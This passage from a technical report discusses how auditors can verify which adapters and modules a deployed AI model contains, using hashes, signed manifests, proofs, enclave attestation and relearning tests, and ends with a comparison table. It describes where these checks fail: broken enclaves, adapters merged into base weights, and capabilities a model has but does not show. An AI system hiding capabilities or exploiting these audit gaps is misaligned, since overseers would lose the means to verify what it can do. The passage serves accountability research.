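Most of that slowdown comes from running without a GPU. Cai and colleagues ran a similar Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own secure mode, and lost less than 3% of total throughput with 64 requests at once and 15% with a single request. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs, which would exclude the largest models.

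In their system, an enclave prepares the model by rounding the full version and signing a record that the small version came from it. They suggest that this preparation step could also cover fine-tuning. An enclave could then merge the hospital's two adapters and certify exactly what went into the result, without showing anyone the files. But auditing a rounded model provides only partial evidence about the original, since rounding can erase part of an adapter.

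Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that an attacker would have to break every maker's enclave to produce a false result. But breaking any one of them would expose the weights and the test questions.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A developer can prove that a module is present by pointing to one file and showing that the system uses it, but to prove that a module is absent, she has to rule out every place it could be. An adapter missing from the model's folder may be on another server that handles certain accounts, or the operator may have merged it into the base weights, leaving no separate file.

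An auditor can rule out merging if the weights on the server have the same hash as a trusted original, such as a published base model. If the hashes differ, the operator may have merged an adapter or only saved the weights in another format. To find out which, the auditor needs both sets of weights so that she can examine the differences between them.

Modules reserved during pretraining are easier to check. An auditor who can open a GRAM model's file can see whether the developer has deleted the virology neurons or only switched them off.

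The best evidence that a running system lacks a module would be an attestation that covers the base model, every adapter the server can load, the tools, and the rules for choosing among them. The attestation would also have to show that the software can't fetch anything else. Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves that start afresh for each user and keep no files afterwards, which helps, but they tested a single model rather than a server with many adapters.

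Even a complete record of a system's modules can't list by subject what the base model's shared weights contain. An outsider can confirm only that the whole model is the same one somebody tested, and must rely on those tests for evidence about its capabilities. Because a model can have a capability that it doesn't show, relearning tests, which measure how quickly further training brings a capability back, give stronger evidence of absence than ordinary questions.

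An attested audit can link a test result to a model's hash. The auditor's program could in principle include a relearning test, which would fine-tune the weights without showing them to the auditor, but an enclave that runs at two tokens a second is far too slow for this.

| Method | Claim it supports | What the verifier must see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | This is the audited file | The file and the auditor's record | What the file does, and whether anyone runs it |
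| Signed manifest | These are the declared files and settings, and this developer vouches for them | The manifest and the files | Anything the developer didn't declare |
| Statistical test of answers | The system behaves like the audited one | Answers from both | Rare triggers, mixed traffic and the cause of any difference |
| Proof of an adapter's calculations | The returned numbers came from a private adapter | Inputs, outputs and the proof | The base model, and whether the adapter is any good |
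| Proof of a whole model's calculations | This model wrote this answer | A commitment to the weights, the answer and the proof | Answers without a proof |
| Proof of training history | Nothing undeclared was added to the starting model | The proof and a commitment to the data | What the starting model already contained |
| Attested hardware | This system is running the audited model; a module is absent, if the record covers everything the system can load | The signed record and the published software | Flaws in the hardware, and anything outside the enclave |
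| Capability and relearning tests | The capability is probably absent | Answers, plus a way to fine-tune the model | Stronger attempts to bring the capability out |
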